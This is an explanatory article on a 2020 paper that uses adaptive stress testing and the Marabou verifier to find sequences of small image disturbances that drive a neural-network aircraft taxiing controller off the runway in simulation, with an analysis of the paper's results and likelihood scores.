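# Kyle Julian's adaptive stress testing of an image-based aircraft taxiing controller

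## The taxiing controller and why testing single images is not enough

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* is a paper by Kyle Julian, Ritchie Lee and Mykel Kochenderfer about how to find failures of a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Julian and Kochenderfer worked at Stanford University and Lee at NASA's Ames Research Center. They posted a preprint in March 2020 and published the paper that September at the IEEE International Conference on Intelligent Transportation Systems. Their method searches for a sequence of small changes to successive images that takes the aircraft off the runway.

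Julian worked on aircraft collision avoidance before turning to this problem. ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots how to turn or climb away from nearby aircraft, looks up its advice in a table so large that it strains the memory of certified avionics. Julian showed that neural networks could replace the table at about a thousandth of the size. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) then proved that such networks keep aircraft apart in two simplified systems. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, by Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, applied a different method to the same problem. The networks in the 2019 proofs have only three inputs each, such as the altitude difference between two aircraft, whereas a camera image has a value for every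 pixel. Nobody has equations that give the exact image for every position, cloud and shadow on a runway.

### From camera image to rudder command

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. It taxis at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport in Washington State, with a camera on its right wing. For steering, its state consists of the crosstrack position *d*, its distance from the centerline in meters, and the heading angle *θ*, its angle to the centerline in degrees. The runway's edges are 10 m from the centerline.

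Once a second, the controller takes an image, estimates *d* and *θ* from it, and sets the rudder. The aircraft then rolls about five meters, and the rudder command affects where it is when the controller takes the next image. Engineers call this a closed loop. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses the term the same way for a similar taxiing system, in which the network receives new images as the aircraft moves.

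The network receives only a 128-pixel version of the camera image. A preprocessing program crops the picture, converts it to grayscale and divides it into an 8 by 16 grid of boxes. Each box becomes one pixel, whose value is the average of the 16 brightest pixels in the box. Painted lines are thin, and a plain average would nearly lose them. Suppose a box held 400 pixels, 16 of them white (1.0) and the rest gray pavement (0.4). The plain average would be 0.42, close to that of bare pavement, while the 16 brightest pixels average 1.0. The program then shifts all 128 pixels by the same amount so that their mean is 0.5. As a result, an even change in brightness has little effect on the input, but a shadow across part of the picture still affects it.

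The 128 values go into a neural network with 32 rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and otherwise outputs zero: relu(*x*) = max(0, *x*). The network's two outputs are its estimates of *d* and *θ*, and a fixed steering law turns them into the rudder command *r*:

*r* = 0.015*d* + 0.008*θ*

If an aircraft is 2 m to the right of the centerline and its nose points 5° to the right, the command is 0.015 × 2 + 0.008 × 5 = 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. A positive command turns the aircraft left. If the nose instead points 3.75° to the left, the two terms cancel and the rudder stays at zero, since the aircraft is already heading back to the centerline. If the network overestimates *d* by 2 m, the command is too high by 0.03, wherever the aircraft is.

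Julian and his co-authors kept the network this small to suit the verifier, a program that either proves a statement about a network's inputs and outputs or returns a counterexample. Each ReLU is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyze. But 32 ReLUs allow up to 2³² patterns, about 4.3 billion. Verifiers rule out most patterns in bulk, but the time they need can still climb steeply as networks grow. In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, including Julian, tested their verifier on two larger taxiing networks, using eight processor cores and allowing an hour per query. It resolved all 100 queries about a network with 128 ReLUs and 84 of the 100 about one with 176. An hour per query is too slow for a search that runs the verifier for every simulated second of taxiing.

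### TaxiNet and TinyTaxiNet

The literature often conflates the Stanford network with Boeing's TaxiNet, which does much the same job. Boeing developed TaxiNet for the Assured Autonomy project of the US defense research agency DARPA. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), TaxiNet also estimates position and heading from a camera on the right wing, and Boeing's main requirement is that it keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centerline. TaxiNet is far larger than the Stanford network. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) lists 24 layers, including five convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the image, and three dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units.

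Later papers call the small Stanford network TinyTaxiNet, a name that covers a family of networks. Wu and colleagues used the name in 2020 for their networks of 128 and 176 ReLUs, citing the stress-testing paper. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020), which Julian also co-authored, describes TinyTaxiNets with 32, 64 and 128 ReLUs that take images of 128 pixels. The smallest has the same number of ReLUs and the same image size as the stress-tested network.

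Some papers drop the "Tiny" from the name. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) describes another TaxiNet, trained on 40,000 X-Plane images of the same runway and the same type of aircraft. *SAVER* (2024) uses the name for the Cessna task at Grant County. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) credits a TaxiNet dataset to the 2020 stress-testing paper, but its network takes images of 27 by 54 pixels, eleven times as many pixels as the Stanford controller takes. Readers have to check the image size and the layers to know which network a "TaxiNet" result concerns.

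### Four hundred ordinary runs

Before they disturbed any images, Julian and colleagues tested the controller in the usual way, by running it 400 times under four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was on average 0.287 m from the centerline and at most 1.015 m from it, within even the 1.5 m limit Boeing sets for its own system.

These are good results, but 400 runs is a small sample for aviation. If the runs are independent samples of the conditions the aircraft will meet, 400 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.75 percent, or one run in 130, at 95 percent confidence. Clouds were also the only weather that varied, so the runs don't show how the controller handles skid marks, puddles, or the moving shadows that Fremont and colleagues found to disrupt Boeing's network.

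They also don't show how the network responds when an image differs slightly from what the simulator renders. With 256 shades of gray, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images of 128 pixels. Most look nothing like a runway, but there are still far too many that do to test them all. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) simulated the same controller from nine starting positions. Every trajectory ended near the centerline, but they noted that this guaranteed nothing about the trajectories they had not simulated.

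### Local robustness, one image at a time

A verifier can at least cover every image close to a given one. Let *a* be an image with pixels *a*₁ to *a*₁₂₈, and let *r*(*a*) be the rudder command it produces. The controller is locally robust at *a* if, for every image *x*,

|*xᵢ* − *aᵢ*| ≤ δ for all pixels *i* implies |*r*(*x*) − *r*(*a*)| ≤ ε.

Here δ is the disturbance size, the most that any one pixel may change on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the largest change in the output that the tester will accept. The verifier searches for an image that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns SAT and the image. If it proves that none exists, it returns UNSAT ("unsatisfiable"), which means the controller is robust at *a*.

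Wu and colleagues asked this kind of question about their two networks' distance estimates, for 200 combinations of image, δ and ε. They let each pixel change by 0.004 to 0.016, or roughly one to four shades of gray, and checked whether the estimate could rise by 3 m or, in other queries, by 9 m. It could in 35 cases. An error of 3 m sounds alarming on a runway whose edge is 10 m from the centerline.

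Whether it is dangerous depends on what happens next. The equations of motion that Katz and colleagues use for the same aircraft make this concrete. With *v* for the speed (5 m/s), *L* for the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m), Δ*t* for the time step and φ for the steering angle, each step updates the state as follows:

*d* ← *d* + *v*Δ*t* sin *θ*

*θ* ← *θ* + (*v*/*L*)Δ*t* tan φ

Suppose for now that an aircraft starts on the centerline, pointing straight ahead, and nothing corrects its course. A steering error of 1° to the same side at every one-second step turns the aircraft by about 1° a second. After ten seconds it points 10° away from the centerline and has drifted 3.9 m from it. If the error is the same size but alternates between left and right, the aircraft ends the ten seconds pointing straight ahead, 0.44 m from the centerline.

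Katz and colleagues write the steering law as φ = −0.74*d* − 0.44*θ*, where the minus signs mean that the aircraft steers back toward the centerline. With this correction restored, a constant error of 1° added to φ makes the aircraft settle 1/0.74 = 1.35 m off the centerline, where the correction and the error balance.

All three histories satisfy the same bound on the error at each step, so a local robustness proof with ε equal to 1° of steering would not distinguish them. A failed robustness check is equally hard to interpret, because a large error on one image may do no harm if the network steers the aircraft back over the next few images. Checks on images from normal taxiing also test robustness near the centerline, but a series of disturbances can push the aircraft to positions and angles that normal taxiing never produces, where the network may be less accurate even without disturbances.

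Julian and Kochenderfer had run into the same problem in their work on collision avoidance. For example, in 2017 they and three colleagues proved that a network advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. In their 2019 paper, Julian and Kochenderfer called such properties "only sanity checks" because they hold at one moment and don't show how the encounter ends. To show that, an analysis has to include the aircraft's motion.

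### Proof, falsification and probability

The two broad ways to examine the whole loop are formal verification, which proves that a property holds in every case a mathematical model allows, and falsification, which searches for a case in which the system fails. One failure refutes a claim of safety. If a long and varied search finds none, that gives some grounds for confidence but does not prove the claim. For the taxiing controller, a proof would need a mathematical description of every image the camera might deliver. X-Plane can render such images one at a time, but it does not supply that description.

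In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), including Lee and Kochenderfer, divide the work still possible with a simulator into three tasks. The survey's notation fits the taxiing problem well. Let **x** be a sequence of disturbances, one for each image, *f*(**x**) the path the aircraft takes, and ψ the set of safe paths, here those that stay within 10 m of the centerline. A model of the disturbances assigns each sequence a probability density *p*(**x**).

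- Falsification: find any **x** for which *f*(**x**) is not in ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all such **x**, find the one with the highest *p*(**x**).
- Failure probability estimation: compute the probability that a sequence drawn from the model leads to a failure.

The second and third tasks are easy to confuse, but they can rank two controllers in opposite orders. One controller might fail on exactly one sequence of disturbances, with a probability of one in a thousand, while another fails on ten thousand sequences, each with a probability of one in a hundred thousand. The first controller's most likely failure is a hundred times as likely as the second's, yet the first fails in 0.1 percent of runs and the second in 10 percent. Someone who certifies aircraft needs the failure rate, but an engineer deciding what to repair may learn more from following a single plausible failure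 step by step.

The distinction still appears in *Algorithms for Validation*, a November 2026 textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues. The book treats falsification and failure probability estimation as sampling-based methods and covers formal methods in a separate part.

Julian and colleagues adopted adaptive stress testing, a method for the second task. It treats the simulator as a black box that one can run but not analyze. The network is the only part of the loop that they could analyze exactly, and they used a verifier to do so.

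## How the search builds a sequence of harmful images

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced adaptive stress testing (AST) in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They used it to look for encounters in which a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system, still let aircraft come dangerously close. Random simulation seldom finds such encounters because they are so rare, so they used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more. Engineers usually use reinforcement learning to train a controller. In AST the controller is already finished, and the learner controls its surroundings and is rewarded for making the controller fail.

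When Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, its surroundings were mainly the simulated pilots, and the learner could influence how they climbed, turned and changed speed. When ACAS X told a pilot to climb or descend, the pilot obeyed after a fixed delay. Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations each. In 18 of them, the search brought the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For the other 82, they could not tell whether such a near miss was impossible or the search had failed to find one.

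AST needs little from the simulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program with its internal state hidden, and the method still worked. Julian and colleagues list four functions that the simulator has to offer:

- Initialize(*s*) loads a state *s*.
- Step(*s*, *a*) advances the simulation by one step from state *s*, given the learner's action *a*.
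- IsTerminal(*s*) returns true if the run is over.
- IsFailure(*s*) returns true if *s* is a failure.

The ACAS X version of adaptive stress testing needed only three simulator functions because its Step function also reported failures. In the taxiing problem, each step lasts one second, and each action is a disturbance to the camera image. A run fails if the aircraft gets more than 10 m from the centerline. It ends without a failure if the aircraft first travels 200 m down the runway, which takes about 40 images at 5 m/s.

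### From 128 numbers to one

In earlier uses of AST, the learner chose only a few numbers at each step. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) describes tests of a simulated car at a crosswalk, in which the learner set six numbers for each pedestrian: two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. A disturbance of the taxiing controller's image has 128 numbers, one for each pixel. Even if each pixel's value could only rise or fall by one fixed amount, the learner would have 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) disturbances to choose from at every step.

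Almost all of these disturbances would do little, because the pixels' effects largely cancel. Suppose, for illustration, that each pixel can push the rudder command up or down by one unit, depending on whether it gets brighter or darker. If all 128 pixels push the same way, the command moves by 128 units. A disturbance chosen by coin flips typically moves it by about 11 units (√128), and the best of 5,000 such disturbances moves it by about 42. If a learner picked pixel values at random, the controller would mostly steer the aircraft back to the centerline, and the learner would learn little about which disturbances to repeat.

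Julian and colleagues leave the pixels to a verifier. The learner chooses only the disturbance size δ and whether to push the rudder command up or down. The verifier then looks for the disturbance within that size that moves the command furthest. With *x* for the current image, *a* for the disturbance and *r* for the rudder command, the problem is to

maximize *r*(*x* + *a*) − *r*(*x*), subject to |*aᵢ*| ≤ δ for every pixel *i*.

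A negative δ denotes a search for the disturbance that lowers the rudder command most. The steering law and the network's last layer are both linear, so Julian and colleagues merged the law into that layer to let the verifier work directly on the rudder command. The fixed mean of 0.5 also restricts the disturbance, since brightening some pixels means darkening others.

### Finding the worst disturbance of a given size

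A verifier answers yes-or-no questions, whereas the search needs to know how far the command can move. Julian and colleagues get that number from a series of queries, each of which asks whether any disturbance up to size δ raises the command by at least ε. SAT shows that the maximum is at least ε, and UNSAT that it is below ε. Their algorithm starts with a lower bound of zero and an upper bound that is safely too high, and then narrows the range between them:

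1. Place *N* values of ε at equal distances between the two bounds.
2. Run the *N* queries in parallel.
3. Raise the lower bound to the largest ε that returned SAT, and keep the disturbance that came with it.
4. Reduce the upper bound to the smallest ε that returned UNSAT.
5. Repeat until the range is no wider than the tolerance.

In the experiments, *N* was 10 and the tolerance was 0.003, the rudder command that the steering law gives for a crosstrack position error of 0.2 m. For example, if the range starts at 0 to 0.3 and the true maximum is 0.1, the ten values of ε are about 0.027 apart. The lowest three return SAT and the other seven return UNSAT, so the maximum must lie between 0.082 and 0.109. The second round splits this range into eleven equal parts and narrows the maximum to between 0.0992 and 0.1017. The algorithm then stops because this range is 0.0025 wide, which is below the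 tolerance.

Plain bisection, which runs one query at a time and halves the range with each, would need seven queries to get below 0.003. The parallel search uses twenty, so it is faster only if the computer can run many queries at once. Julian and colleagues used a desktop with six processor cores.

Their verifier, Marabou, handles each query by fixing ReLUs as on or off, one at a time. For the ReLUs not yet fixed, it replaces the exact rule with looser linear constraints. If this easier problem has no solution, Marabou can discard every on/off pattern that includes the settings fixed so far. If it has a solution that also obeys the exact rules, Marabou has found a disturbance and returns SAT. Otherwise, it fixes another ReLU and repeats the check. An UNSAT answer relies on Marabou having discarded every branch correctly. Later versions can produce a certificate for an UNSAT answer, as *Marabou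 2.0* (2024) describes, but only for some of the verifier's features.

Repeated queries waste effort because each one searches much of the same space as the last. In *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, Julian and his co-authors built the maximization into Marabou, creating an extended program called MarabouOpt. It stores the largest output it has found. For each set of decisions about the ReLUs, the looser linear problem gives an upper bound on the output. If MarabouOpt has already found an output of 9 and the bound for a branch is 7, it can drop the whole branch.

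They tested this on 180 queries about their three TinyTaxiNets, with a limit of two hours per query. MarabouOpt solved 126 of them in 6,144 seconds, while bisection with the ordinary Marabou solved 120 in 20,237 seconds. MIPVerify, an existing program that passes the whole problem to a general-purpose optimizer, solved all 180 in 3,150 seconds. None of the runs used parallel queries, so the comparison doesn't show how much time MarabouOpt would have saved in the stress test.

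The stress test may not have needed an exact maximum, because a sequence of images that takes the aircraft off the runway is a failure whether or not each disturbance was the worst possible. The same paper also reports tests of methods that follow the network's gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes raise the output fastest. These usually took less than a second and often came close to the true maximum, though some fell well short. In the stress test, Julian and colleagues compared Marabou only with picking the best of 5,000 random disturbances, which took about as long, so it is unclear how well a gradient method would have done.

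### Rewarding likely failures

With the pixels settled, the learner has to choose a sequence of disturbances *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁. Julian and colleagues want the most likely sequence that ends in a failure:

maximize *p*(*a*₀) × *p*(*a*₁) × … × *p*(*a*ₜ₋₁), subject to IsFailure(*s*ₜ).

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability density of a disturbance. They define it as a normal distribution in the disturbance size, with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

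*p*(*a*) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−δ²/(2σ²)).

Small disturbances are therefore more likely than large ones. The pattern of a disturbance doesn't affect its likelihood, so a faint shadow and a scatter of unrelated bright and dark pixels with the same δ are equally likely under this model. Multiplying the densities also assumes that disturbances are independent from one second to the next, although a smudge on a real lens would remain.

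Julian and colleagues chose the normal distribution without fitting it to measured camera noise. The ACAS X tests had a firmer basis for their probability densities, because Lee and colleagues took them from a statistical model of how aircraft fly, which Kochenderfer and colleagues had fitted to radar records from all of US airspace.

A reinforcement learner cannot work with the constrained problem directly, since it only tries to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function has three cases:

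- 0 if the state is a failure;
- log *p*(*a*) if the run continues;
- −α − β × Dist(*s*) if the run ends without a failure.

Dist(*s*) measures how far the final state is from a failure. For taxiing, a natural choice is the distance left to the runway's edge. The constants α and β are very large, so even an unlikely failure gets a higher reward than a run that stays on the runway. Among runs without a failure, the β term gives a higher reward to those that came closer to one, so the learner can improve before it finds its first failure. In their crosswalk test, Koren and colleagues set the penalty at 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian.

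Once the learner can produce failures, the middle case decides which of them it prefers. The sum of the logarithms over a run is the logarithm of the product of the densities, so maximizing the total reward also maximizes the likelihood of the sequence. Written out, the reward for one step is

log *p*(*a*) = −log(σ√(2π)) − δ²/(2σ²).

The first term is the same at every step. The second grows with the square of δ, so one disturbance of 0.04 adds the same penalty through this term as four of 0.02. The learner's task therefore involves a tradeoff between a few strong disturbances and many weak ones.

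### Tree search and deep Q-learning

Julian and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, both of which choose δ from a short list of evenly spaced values from −δₘₐₓ to δₘₐₓ. With two values and a δₘₐₓ of 0.035, the list is −0.035 and 0.035. With six, it also contains ±0.021 and ±0.007. A list with an even number of values never includes zero, so the algorithm has to disturb every image, and with only two values it has to do so at full strength.

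Monte Carlo tree search keeps a tree of the sequences it has tried. The root is a state with the aircraft near the centerline, each branch is a choice of δ, and each node is the state that the choice leads to. For every node *s* and choice *a*, the algorithm stores the number of visits to the node, *N*(*s*); the number of times it made that choice there, *N*(*s*, *a*); and its estimate of the total reward that follows, *Q*(*s*, *a*).

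Each iteration begins with selection. The algorithm walks down from the root and, at each node, takes the existing branch with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*√(log *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*)).

The second term is a bonus for choices the algorithm has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 visits to a node, the algorithm has pushed the rudder command up 90 times, with an estimated reward of −150, and down 10 times, with an estimate of −170. If *c* is 100, the value Lee and colleagues used for ACAS X, the bonuses are about 23 and 68. The scores are then −127 and −102, so the algorithm pushes the command down. The bonus for pushing down shrinks with each further attempt, and if the estimate stays poor, the algorithm goes back to pushing up. The bonus matters for taxiing because a right turn may look useless until a later left turn builds on it.

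In the expansion step, the algorithm tries a choice that is new at the current node, simulates one second of taxiing and adds the resulting state to the tree. It first estimates the state's value from rollouts, which are runs that continue with random choices until they end or reach a set depth. Full rollouts in X-Plane are slow, so Julian and colleagues computed a set of them in advance and interpolated between them to estimate the values of new states. Finally, the algorithm uses the result to update the running average *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every choice on the path. Over many iterations, it explores the sequences with the highest rewards more often.

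The tree covers only one starting state, so an aircraft that begins 3 m to the left and points 10° to the right needs a new tree. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019), the paper from which Julian and colleagues took their reward function, addresses the same problem for a car approaching a crosswalk. A car that starts 30 m from the crosswalk may fail differently from one that starts 40 m away, and running a separate search for every combination of positions and speeds soon becomes impractical. Koren and Kochenderfer trained a single neural network to choose disturbances for the whole range of starting states.

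Deep Q-learning does this for the taxiing problem. It trains a neural network, separate from the controller, to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) for any state and each δ on the list. At each step the algorithm usually picks the δ with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random to keep exploring. It then adjusts the network to bring its estimate closer to the reward it received plus the highest estimate for the next state. It also stores past steps and trains on them repeatedly. Because nearby states share one network, training on a state 2 m from the centerline also changes the estimates at 2.1 m.

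Julian and colleagues started these training runs at random positions up to 5 m from the centerline and at angles of up to 20° to it, the same ranges as in their 400 ordinary runs. The trained network can then pick disturbances from any starting state in those ranges. Training took 24 to 36 hours, compared with 1 to 6 hours for a tree search from one starting state. If each tree search takes six hours, deep Q-learning takes less time in total once there are more than a few starting states to test. In the crosswalk test, however, Koren and colleagues found that a different deep learning algorithm needed fewer simulation steps than tree search even for a single starting state.

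### Gaps in the search

The search tries only the most extreme disturbance for each δ. Under the chosen disturbance model, this restriction does not by itself prevent the search from finding the most likely failure, because a disturbance affects the aircraft's path only through the rudder command. Suppose a disturbance of size 0.03 raises the command by 0.05, and the most extreme one of that size raises it by 0.08. As δ shrinks from 0.03 to zero, the largest possible increase falls smoothly from 0.08 to zero, so at some smaller δ it is exactly 0.05. The extreme disturbance at that δ has the same effect on the aircraft and is more likely under the model because it is smaller. This argument would fail if the model also took the disturbance's pattern into account, because a large but ordinary shadow could then be more likely than a small, contrived change to scattered pixels.

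It also requires that δ can take any value, and here δ takes only a few. If the most likely failure needs a disturbance of 0.025 at some step, the search cannot find that failure using a list that jumps from 0.021 to 0.035. A longer list would reduce the error but greatly increase the number of sequences. Over 40 steps, going from two choices to six raises the number from about a trillion to about 10³¹. Deep Q-learning needs a list because it cannot handle a continuous range of disturbances, as Corso and colleagues note in their survey. Julian and colleagues left continuous values of δ to future work.

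Neither algorithm can go through so many sequences. Marabou's answer for each image is exact to within the tolerance, but the sequence as a whole has no such guarantee. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that finding the most likely failure is valuable because its likelihood is an upper limit on that of every other failure. A less likely failure doesn't provide this limit. They also warn that AST is "susceptible to local convergence", meaning that it can settle on a failure that no small change improves, even if a likelier one exists elsewhere. The likelihood of a failure found by the taxiing search is therefore only a lower limit on that of the most likely failure under the model.

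AST also tends to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed this in tests of a self-driving car, and they found a wider range of failures by adding knowledge about driving to the search. The taxiing reward has no term for variety, so engineers who repair one weakness have to run the search again to look for others.

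## What the search found and how likely the failures are

Julian and colleagues report twelve experiments with the verifier, nine using tree search and three using deep Q-learning. For each, they set the largest disturbance size, δₘₐₓ, and how many values of δ the algorithm could choose from. As before, a run fails if the aircraft gets more than 10 m from the centerline within 200 m.

| Algorithm | Values of δ | δₘₐₓ | Steps to failure | Mean size | Log-likelihood |
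|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 | 0.020 | no failure | | |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.027 | no failure | | |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.028 | 26 | 0.028 | −125.812 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.029 | 24 | 0.029 | −122.975 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.035 | 21 | 0.035 | −147.923 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.040 | 11 | 0.040 | −98.108 |
| Tree search | 3 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.030 | −215.913 |
| Tree search | 4 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.031 | −213.871 |
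| Tree search | 6 | 0.035 | 46 | 0.028 | −249.541 |
| Deep Q-learning | 2 | 0.035 | 28 | 0.035 | −197.23 |
| Deep Q-learning | 4 | 0.035 | 39 | 0.033 | −252.94 |
| Deep Q-learning | 6 | 0.035 | 27 | 0.0318 | −166.67 |

The log-likelihood is the sum of log *p*(*a*) over all steps. The closer it is to zero, the more likely the failure is under the disturbance model.

### How strong the disturbances have to be

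Tree search found no failure at δ = 0.020 or 0.027 but found one at 0.028, which is about seven of 256 shades of gray per pixel. The true threshold may be lower, because tree search could have missed a failure at 0.027.

The way the aircraft leaves the runway depends on δ. At 0.040, pushing the command up at every step steers the aircraft off the left side in 11 steps. At 0.035, the same constant push doesn't take it off the runway, but tree search found a sequence that does. The sequence first lowers the command, turning the aircraft right, and then raises it, turning the aircraft sharply left and off the runway. With six values of δ, the aircraft swings back and forth across the centerline, which Julian and colleagues compare to a pendulum gaining momentum. That run lasted 46 steps. An aircraft heading straight down the runway covers 200 m in 40 steps, so this one must have spent much of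 the run at a steep angle to the centerline.

Momentum probably explains only part of this. In the simplified equations of motion that Katz and colleagues use for the same aircraft, the controller's response to the heading angle damps any swing. A rough calculation with these equations shows that if every push changes the steering angle by the same amount, the best alternating sequence takes the aircraft only about 2 percent further out than a constant push. If X-Plane's aircraft behaves similarly, the swing must help mainly by taking the aircraft to places where a disturbance of the same size has a larger effect on the rudder.

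For comparison, Julian and colleagues ran the tree search using the best of 5,000 random disturbances at each step instead of the one Marabou found. The random disturbances had much less effect. With δₘₐₓ at 0.035, the aircraft never got more than 5 m from the centerline.

Theory predicts a gap of this kind. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves it for linear classifiers, which decide by whether a weighted sum of the inputs is above or below a threshold. Random noise has to be larger than the worst-case disturbance by a factor of roughly √*n* to change the result, where *n* is the number of inputs. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the comparison to nonlinear classifiers. Taking the best of 5,000 random disturbances makes up some of the difference. By the earlier estimate of 42 units out of 128, random disturbances of 0.035 would be about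 as strong as Marabou's at 0.011. Marabou's disturbances at 0.020 did not move the aircraft beyond 5 m either, so the comparison shows only that the search needs well-aimed disturbances.

### The gaps between the dashes

To find out why the controller failed, Julian and colleagues examined the images from the failure with two values of δ at 0.035. They turned each disturbed 128-pixel image back into a full camera picture by brightening or darkening the matching parts of the original, since many different pictures shrink to the same 128 pixels. In these pictures, the lines along the runway's edges are so dark that they are hard to see, which suggests that the network relies on them to estimate the aircraft's position.

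The centerline is dashed, and at steps 14 and 15 the aircraft crossed it in the gap between two dashes. The disturbances at these steps were no larger than the earlier ones, but they changed the rudder command much more. Julian and colleagues suspected that the network is easier to mislead in the gaps, so they ran the same disturbance policy from other starting points along the runway, which shifted where the aircraft crossed the centerline. The aircraft reached the edge of the runway when it crossed between dashes, but stayed on the runway when it crossed elsewhere.

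This replay is the most convincing evidence in the paper because it could have contradicted the explanation but didn't. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the gaps, since a new starting point changes every image in the run. Repeating the search with a solid centerline painted in the simulator would have isolated it better. Still, the result gives engineers something specific to repair, which a list of 21 harmful images would not. The 400 ordinary runs were unlikely to reveal the weakness because the edge lines were visible throughout.

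### Comparing failures of different lengths

Julian and colleagues describe their method as a search for the most likely failure. Their published numbers are enough to check this, but the calculations below are not in the paper.

In the experiments with two values of δ, every disturbance has the same size, so every step contributes equally to the log-likelihood. All four failures that tree search found this way fit the formula

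log-likelihood per step = −½(δ/0.01)² − 0.919.

For δ = 0.028, this gives −3.92 − 0.919 = −4.839, where 0.919 is the logarithm of √(2π). Over 26 such steps, the total is −125.8, which matches the table, so the standard deviation σ must be 0.01.

The failure with the strongest disturbances has the best score of the four, −98.1. It takes only 11 disturbances, each four standard deviations from zero. The failure at 0.028 takes 26 disturbances of 2.8 standard deviations each, which adds up to a lower score.

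The published scores don't quite match the paper's definition of *p*(*a*), which has an additional factor of 1/σ. With σ = 0.01, this factor adds 4.605 to the log-likelihood of every step. A failure with 26 steps gains 119.7 and one with 11 steps gains only 50.7, which is enough to change the order:

| δ | Steps | Published score | Score with *p*(*a*) as defined | Sum of −½(δ/σ)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
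| 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 | −6.1 | −101.9 |
| 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 | −12.5 | −100.9 |
| 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 | −51.2 | −128.6 |
| 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 | −47.5 | −88.0 |

The failure at 0.028 now comes first by a wide margin. The order differs because the published scores measure δ in standard deviations, while the definition measures it on the pixel scale from 0 to 1. A probability density is a probability per unit, so its value depends on the unit. Changing the unit would shift every score equally if all failures had the same number of steps, but one has 26 and another has 11, so the order changes.

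*Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs, 2021) describes the same problem in programming languages for statistical models. In one example, a program draws a person's height at random and then, with probability one half, takes into account a measurement of 2 m. The estimated average height is about 1.81 m if the program works in meters, but about 170 cm if it works in centimeters. Half of the program's runs are weighted by a density and the other half are not, so changing the unit changes how much each half counts toward the average.

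Rewarding the learner with *p*(*a*) as defined would also let it make a failure "more likely" just by delaying the failure. Log *p*(*a*) is positive for any disturbance smaller than about 0.027, so each additional weak disturbance improves the score.

Dropping the constant solves the problem, because the sum of −½(δ/σ)² has no unit and an undisturbed step adds nothing to it. The sum puts the four failures in the same order as the published scores, and changing σ would not affect that order. In one of their examples, Koren and colleagues similarly replaced the log-likelihood with the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single number is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. Adding up this distance over the steps again puts the failure at 0.040 first, with a total of 44, compared with between 69 and 74 for the other three.

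Jacobs instead proposes replacing each density with the probability of landing in a small interval, then letting the interval shrink. For the taxiing failures, this also favors the one at 0.040, but only because it has the fewest steps. As the intervals shrink, each additional step multiplies the probability by a number close to zero. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, agrees that weighting by densities can give wrong results but objects to Jacobs's remedy, showing that the limits can produce numbers that do not form a single probability distribution.

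Any exact sequence of continuous disturbances has probability zero, so probabilities must be calculated for ranges of sequences. If the disturbances are normally distributed with σ = 0.01, the probability that 11 in a row all push the command up by at least 0.040 is about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰. The probability of 26 in a row of at least 0.028, each in the required direction, is about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁸. If σ were 0.04 instead, the probability for the 11 disturbances would be about two in a billion. The ranking of the failures by likelihood is thus fairly robust, but their absolute likelihood depends almost entirely on σ, which nobody measured.

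### A better failure that the search missed

Tree search did not always find the best failure available to it. The experiments with three, four and six values of δ at 0.035 all included −0.035 and 0.035, so the search could have returned the 21-step failure from the experiment with two values, which scores −147.9. Instead it returned failures with lower scores of −215.9, −213.9 and −249.5.

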